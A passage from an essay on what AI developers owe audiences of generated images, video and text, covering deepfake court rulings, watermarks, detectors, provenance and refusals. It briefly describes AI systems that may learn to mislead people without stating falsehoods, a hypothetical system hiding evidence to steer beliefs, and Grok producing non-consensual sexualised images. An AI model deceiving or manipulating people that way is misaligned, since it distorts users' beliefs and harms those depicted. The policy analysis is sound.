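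Other states' laws have had mixed results in court. In October 2024, Texas's highest criminal court struck down a law against deceiving voters about who had sent a campaign message. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes in January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical site The Babylon Bee. In 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block Minnesota's law but did not decide whether it was constitutional. Minnesota's law applies only if the depicted person did not consent, so it would not stop a candidate from approving a fake of himself that misled voters.

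These rulings mainly concern what speakers may publish and what they must add to it. Rules that make toolmakers embed a hidden mark, as California's AI Transparency Act does, may be easier to defend. The mark does not interrupt a joke or cover the screen, and viewers can choose whether to look for it. Toolmakers could still object that the state is compelling their speech, and a court might agree.

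## What AI developers owe to audiences

EU and Californian laws already require some developers to mark what their generators produce. A company could obey those laws and still think it owes nothing to people who see what its customers make but never use its products themselves. Its best argument would be that it has deceived nobody.

### Whether a toolmaker deceives anyone

The company whose generator was used to make the coup video made no claim about Paris. Someone else chose the subject and posted the clip, and the company did not know it existed. The argument from deception applies to someone who invites viewers to trust a scene, which the company did not do. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, accordingly treats misleading content that people produce with generative AI as a type of its own. The case is different when a lonely user takes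 a chatbot for a friend, because the company's own product has misled its customer.

An AI developer is not lying when someone else uses its tools to deceive viewers, but it may still owe those viewers something, because people can share responsibility for a deception they don't carry out themselves. Suppose a shop owner sells convincing police uniforms, knowing that some customers use them to stop drivers and demand cash. If the owner could sew in a cheap tag that any driver could check, but doesn't, the drivers have a fair complaint against the shop as well as the impostors. The strength of that complaint depends on what the owner could foresee, what prevention would have cost, and whether anyone else could have prevented the fraud.

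Developers can foresee the kind of fake a tool might produce, even if they can't foresee a particular one. Wu and colleagues recount that Google added an image generator to Google Earth in July 2026 and withdrew it within a day, after misleading reconstructions spread from the map. A tool that imitates satellite pictures or news footage calls for more care than one that draws cartoons, because viewers rely on the real ones as records.

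Preventing deception costs developers fairly little, at least for pictures and sound. Software adds an invisible watermark automatically, and the customer can't see or hear any difference. Developers may lose more money if customers switch to a rival that doesn't add watermarks.

Nobody later in the chain can fully replace the developer. A deceiver will not label his own clip, platforms can read only the marks that exist, and detectors that judge by appearance make many mistakes. Developers can also stop some items before anyone posts them, so platforms don't have to find them. Leibowicz and Cardona describe how Synthesia, which makes AI video software, reviews its customers' videos when they are created and has stopped misleading ones about sexual health and cryptocurrency.

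This answer is weaker when the user is the deceiver. Doug chose to mislead voters about Ethel, and the developer's failures don't make him less to blame. The developer owes viewers only a reasonable way to find out. If Doug needs special software to remove the mark, the developer has probably done enough, but if an ordinary screenshot removes it, the developer has relied on a mark that it knows will often fail. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that a screenshot can destroy metadata and gives this as a reason for adding watermarks to the company's images. If Doug uses another company's unmarked tool, the first company has no part in the deception.

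Developers' duty to mark generated pictures is clearest when nobody means to deceive, because once someone copies a picture without its caption, the developer's mark may be the only evidence left that it was generated.

### Tarsney's stricter standard

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that AI content should meet stricter standards against deception than people apply to each other. People tolerate a good deal of mild deception, as when a lawyer professes confidence in a client she doubts, or a carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a better one. The damage is manageable because listeners expect this and nobody is vastly better at persuasion than everyone else. An AI system can tailor messages to millions of people at once, and may learn to mislead them without saying anything false. People may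 also come to rely on it as heavily as Tarsney relies on his navigation app, which could easily route him past a particular restaurant.

The usual definition of deception fits AI badly because it requires an intention to deceive. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has intentions, and the people running a campaign that sends thousands of machine-written messages may not know that some of them mislead. Tarsney therefore defines deception by its effect. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think.

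Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a minister took a bribe. With all the public evidence and time to consider it, she would say 50%. An AI-written article that moves her estimate to either 10% or 90% is deceptive, because it leaves her 40 points from her considered view when she started 20 points away. For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence.

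He treats manipulation the same way, but in terms of choices instead of beliefs. The cloned Biden call was manipulative if it persuaded a New Hampshire voter to stay home and she would think that the worse choice if she knew everything relevant.

Tarsney writes about text but thinks much of his discussion also applies to images and video. The coup video is deceptive under his definition, whatever its maker intended. The copy that someone like Hank shares in good faith is also deceptive, although Hank has done nothing wrong. An accurate but unlabelled reconstruction of a protest brings viewers closer to the truth about the protest but further from the truth about whether a camera was there, so it deceives them only about the camera.

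The definition does not assume that the listener reasons well, so it seems to imply that an accurate answer deceives a committed conspiracy theorist if it weakens a belief she would keep after seeing all the evidence. Tarsney has a reason to accept this sort of result. If developers or regulators decided which beliefs were rational, they could train systems to promote their own beliefs. His example is a system that hides evidence of a vaccine's side effects to lead people to the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

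The definition applies to statements rather than people, so it does not settle who is responsible for a deceptive one. Developers could still use it to measure deception by comparing what people believe before they see a system's output, after they see it, and after they examine the evidence at length. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of working hours for a single model, and so proposes "defensive systems", AI programs that would flag misleading output and add the missing context.

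Both people and defensive systems would need to know where the output came from. Tarsney wants three additions to rules that only require AI content to identify itself:

- **Which bot?** The content would name the exact version of the model, so that a record of misleading output could follow it.
- **What prompt?** The content would carry the instructions behind it, which would show whether someone had asked the model to mislead.
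- **Original output.** The content would carry the full, unedited result, so that nobody could quote it selectively.

A scannable code could link to all three. For the coup video, the prompt would be enough, because a request for a fake news report needs little further explanation. But prompts can contain private information, so publishing them would raise the same privacy problem as detailed provenance records, probably in a worse form.

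The stricter standard changes more for text than for lifelike pictures. By ordinary moral standards, passing off an invented scene as footage is already wrong, while the carmaker's advertisement is excusable. For pictures, Tarsney mainly removes the question of intent, which makes it harder for a developer to reply that it meant no harm.

### Two lists of duties

A developer that thinks only about the people depicted will ask for consent, block real likenesses and remove content when someone complains. Each measure also helps some viewers, but only as a side effect.

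| What a developer can do | Does it protect depicted people? | Does it protect audiences? |
|---|---|---|
| Require consent before cloning a face or voice | Yes | Not from a consented replica that misleads |
| Block requests for real likenesses | Yes | Only from fakes of real people |
| Take down items it hosts after a complaint | Yes | Only those who have not yet seen the item |
| Mark lifelike output even when it shows no real person | No | Yes |
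| Turn marks on by default | Yes, by helping them show that a clip is fake | Yes |
| Open its detector to everyone | Yes, in the same way | Yes |
| Help people authenticate genuine recordings | Yes, when a real recording clears them | Yes |
| Refuse to fabricate some kinds of evidence | Sometimes | Yes |

AI developers have to turn marking on by default because viewers can't control the user's settings. If marking were optional, deceptive users would leave it off and many honest users would never think to turn it on.

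AI developers also have a duty to help people show that genuine recordings are real, because their generators add to the doubt that the bystander in Lyon has to overcome. This duty is weaker than the duty to mark synthetic media, since each developer causes only part of that doubt. It would be reasonable to expect more from the largest developers.

Refusing harmful requests matters where disclosure would come too late or never reach the viewer. Clark and Lewandowsky found that about half of the viewers they warned still relied on a fake confession. Someone who submits a forged invoice will remove any label first. In April 2026 Chinese journalists tested AI tools that replaced the portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents in response to ordinary conversational requests. Wu and colleagues want developers to scrutinise requests for identity cards, company notices, medical scans,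 crisis scenes and real likenesses, and to block forged documents and intimate images made without consent. They recommend testing series of edits as well as single requests, because a user can fix a forgery's flaws one small change at a time.

How far a developer should go depends on whether the item has honest uses. A realistic passport in a stranger's name has very few. A video of a collapsed bridge is useful to film-makers and people who plan emergency drills, so marking it makes more sense than refusing to generate it. But marking does not make every use acceptable. The same review mentions someone whom Chinese authorities detained for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post carried an AI label. The developer could hardly have known from the request that somebody would present the scene as a real emergency.

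### A detector for every generator

In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues propose that nobody should release an AI generator to the public without also releasing a detector shown to identify its output reliably. They report that an earlier version of the proposal influenced the EU's AI Act.

The case for asking developers to help identify machine-made work starts from accountability. Schools, newspapers and courts hold people responsible for what they write, and this breaks down when someone can hand in work they did not produce and may not have read. Readers therefore need to know whether a machine made the work, however good it is. Outsiders who build detectors are always at a disadvantage, because a developer can train the next generator to remove any difference they find between machine and human work. The developer is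 in a better position, since it can add a difference on purpose or keep a record of what its generator produces.

With logging, the developer stores everything its generator produces, and a detector searches this private log for a match, as a plagiarism checker does. Logging detects reworded text more reliably than a watermark in the choice of words does. The developer can also see the prompts, so it can leave out text that a person wrote and the model only tidied up. That would help a mourner whose eulogy carries a watermark because Claude translated it. But the developer would have to store its customers' conversations, which many customers would dislike more than a watermark.

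Knott and colleagues leave the definition of "reliable" to technical standards that can change with the technology, but they want those standards to focus on avoiding false alarms, which damage the reputations of people who did their own work. Detectors with strict thresholds miss many short texts, so the duty to provide detectors would help teachers more than readers of social media posts.

Their best evidence that the duty has to be general comes from OpenAI. They cite a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the company had a detector for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, and had debated for two years whether to release it. In a survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had such a detector and a rival did not. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* gives another reason for keeping OpenAI's text watermark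 private, the risk that people would get around it. Neither problem had gone away when OpenAI announced a text watermark for the EU in October 2026, but the law had changed.

### What companies do in late 2026

OpenAI and Google mark much of their AI-generated content by default. OpenAI adds signed metadata and a SynthID watermark to supported images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, and a watermark to supported audio. It adds a visible mark only if the user asks for one. Google watermarks most of its AI text, images, audio and video, according to Information Age. These marks go on pictures of empty railway bridges as well as pictures of politicians, so they serve audiences in a way that consent rules do not.

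Whether AI-generated text carries a watermark still depends heavily on the law. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reports that OpenAI's watermark covers text and code generated in the EU, so a French reader can still come across an unmarked ChatGPT article generated in Canada. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains that Anthropic went further by watermarking text from all its newer Claude models, without letting users switch the watermark off.

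Meta and Microsoft have signed the marking section of the EU's code, promising marking and detection, though Meta has often failed to label its own generator's output. xAI has not signed.

Public detectors are now easy to find for the two largest providers. People can ask Gemini, Search or Chrome to check for Google's watermark, as Google DeepMind describes. For video, Google shows which seconds of sound or picture contain the watermark. Both Gemini and Google's separate detector require people to sign in, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, so viewers who don't want a Google account need one to find out whether a Google tool deceived them.

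OpenAI's *Content provenance* includes an example of the result that software developers get from the company's checker, which gives the issuer, a general model name and the time of generation. These details partly answer Tarsney's question "which bot?" but not "what prompt?", and OpenAI says the checker does not identify who made an item or why.

Developers offer less help with genuine recordings. Google's checker in Gemini reads Content Credentials even on files made without AI, and Wu and colleagues list a free Google software library that reads and verifies these records. OpenAI is on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard, but its own checker detects only signs of OpenAI's tools, so it would not help the bystander in Lyon.

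In deciding what their tools should refuse to make, companies have responded most visibly to wrongs against the people depicted. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent for the personal information used to make sexualised deepfakes with Grok. The commissioner cited news estimates of about 1.8 million such images since 29 December 2025, and more than 6,000 an hour by 8 January, but did not settle on a figure. The companies promised quarterly reports and yearly independent audits, and the commissioner reserved judgment on whether these would work. xAI has also introduced an identifier that helps it trace abusive requests made through its developer interface. Tracing helps both audiences and the people depicted, but the finding concerned consent and would not have covered a fake image of a bridge.

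Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the least control over how their models are used. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 runs on a user's own computer, where the company's moderators can't reach it, and accepts up to ten reference pictures, while Alibaba's hosted Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro accepts at most three. Ideogram restricts the weights of its 4.0 model to non-commercial use by licence, not by a technical barrier. The European Commission lists Black Forest Labs and Mistral, which have released open-weight models, among the signatories of the marking section, but not Alibaba, Tencent or Ideogram.

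### Objections to these duties

Once people can download an open-weight model, they can delete the code that marks its output, and the developer cannot log what they generate. Knott and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop companies from releasing the weights of the most capable new models. Tarsney says only that distributing models widely would make even minimal transparency rules much harder to enforce.

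Banning the release of model weights would be a drastic way to protect viewers from mistakes about origin, and it would not recall the models that people already have. A developer that publishes weights can still ship its model with marking switched on, and many users who don't care either way will leave it on. But a company that chooses to publish the weights of a lifelike video generator can easily foresee that some users will turn marking off, so it can't excuse the missing marks by saying that it has lost control of the model.

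**Competition from unmarked tools.** A company that marks its output may lose customers without protecting anyone, because deceivers can move to a tool without marks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people post 1,000 lifelike clips from one company's generator, and 100 are meant to deceive. If marking drives away only the deceivers, 900 marked clips remain. If it also drives away 30% of the other clips, 630 remain. That loss is the reason for rules that bind every company. Marking also benefits developers by helping them keep their models' output out of the training data, since models get worse if they train on it indiscriminately.

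**Satire and art.** Hidden marks hardly burden artists, because audiences don't see them. Visible labels can break the mood of a film, and Leibowicz and Cardona recommend labelling creative work differently from informative work, not exempting it. The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya* put halos over the people whose faces they had altered, so the disclosure became part of the film. Refusals to generate content are a greater threat to artists, since a filter that blocks every realistic explosion also blocks those meant for war films. This is a good reason for developers to keep the list of refusals short and to publish it.

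Knott and colleagues suggest that moderating AI content may raise fewer free speech problems, because the person who posts it did not express it himself. They accept that he has more rights the more he contributed. But this underrates how much a person can express by posting AI content. Someone who asks for a picture of a minister asleep in parliament and posts it is mocking the minister, however little work it took.

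**False reassurance.** A viewer may take a blank result from a detector as proof that a clip is genuine. OpenAI had already warned Partnership on AI that policymakers and the public might be overconfident about such signals, and its checker gives no verdict when it finds nothing. That is the right design, but most people will want a definite answer. If a viewer tries two companies' checkers and both find nothing, she may trust the clip more than she should, although neither result rules out a tool that leaves no mark.

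A positive result from a watermark detector is much more useful than a negative one. In July 2026 Google's detector helped expose a hoax photograph of an American senator in hospital, which a wary viewer could not have identified as fake by looking more closely. Withdrawing detectors to avoid false reassurance would lose results like this, so it would be better to print a detector's limits beside its result. Wu and colleagues ask developers to publish how often their watermarks survive and how many items they tested. A company that knows its watermark survives seven out of ten ordinary reposts can tell viewers so when its detector finds nothing.
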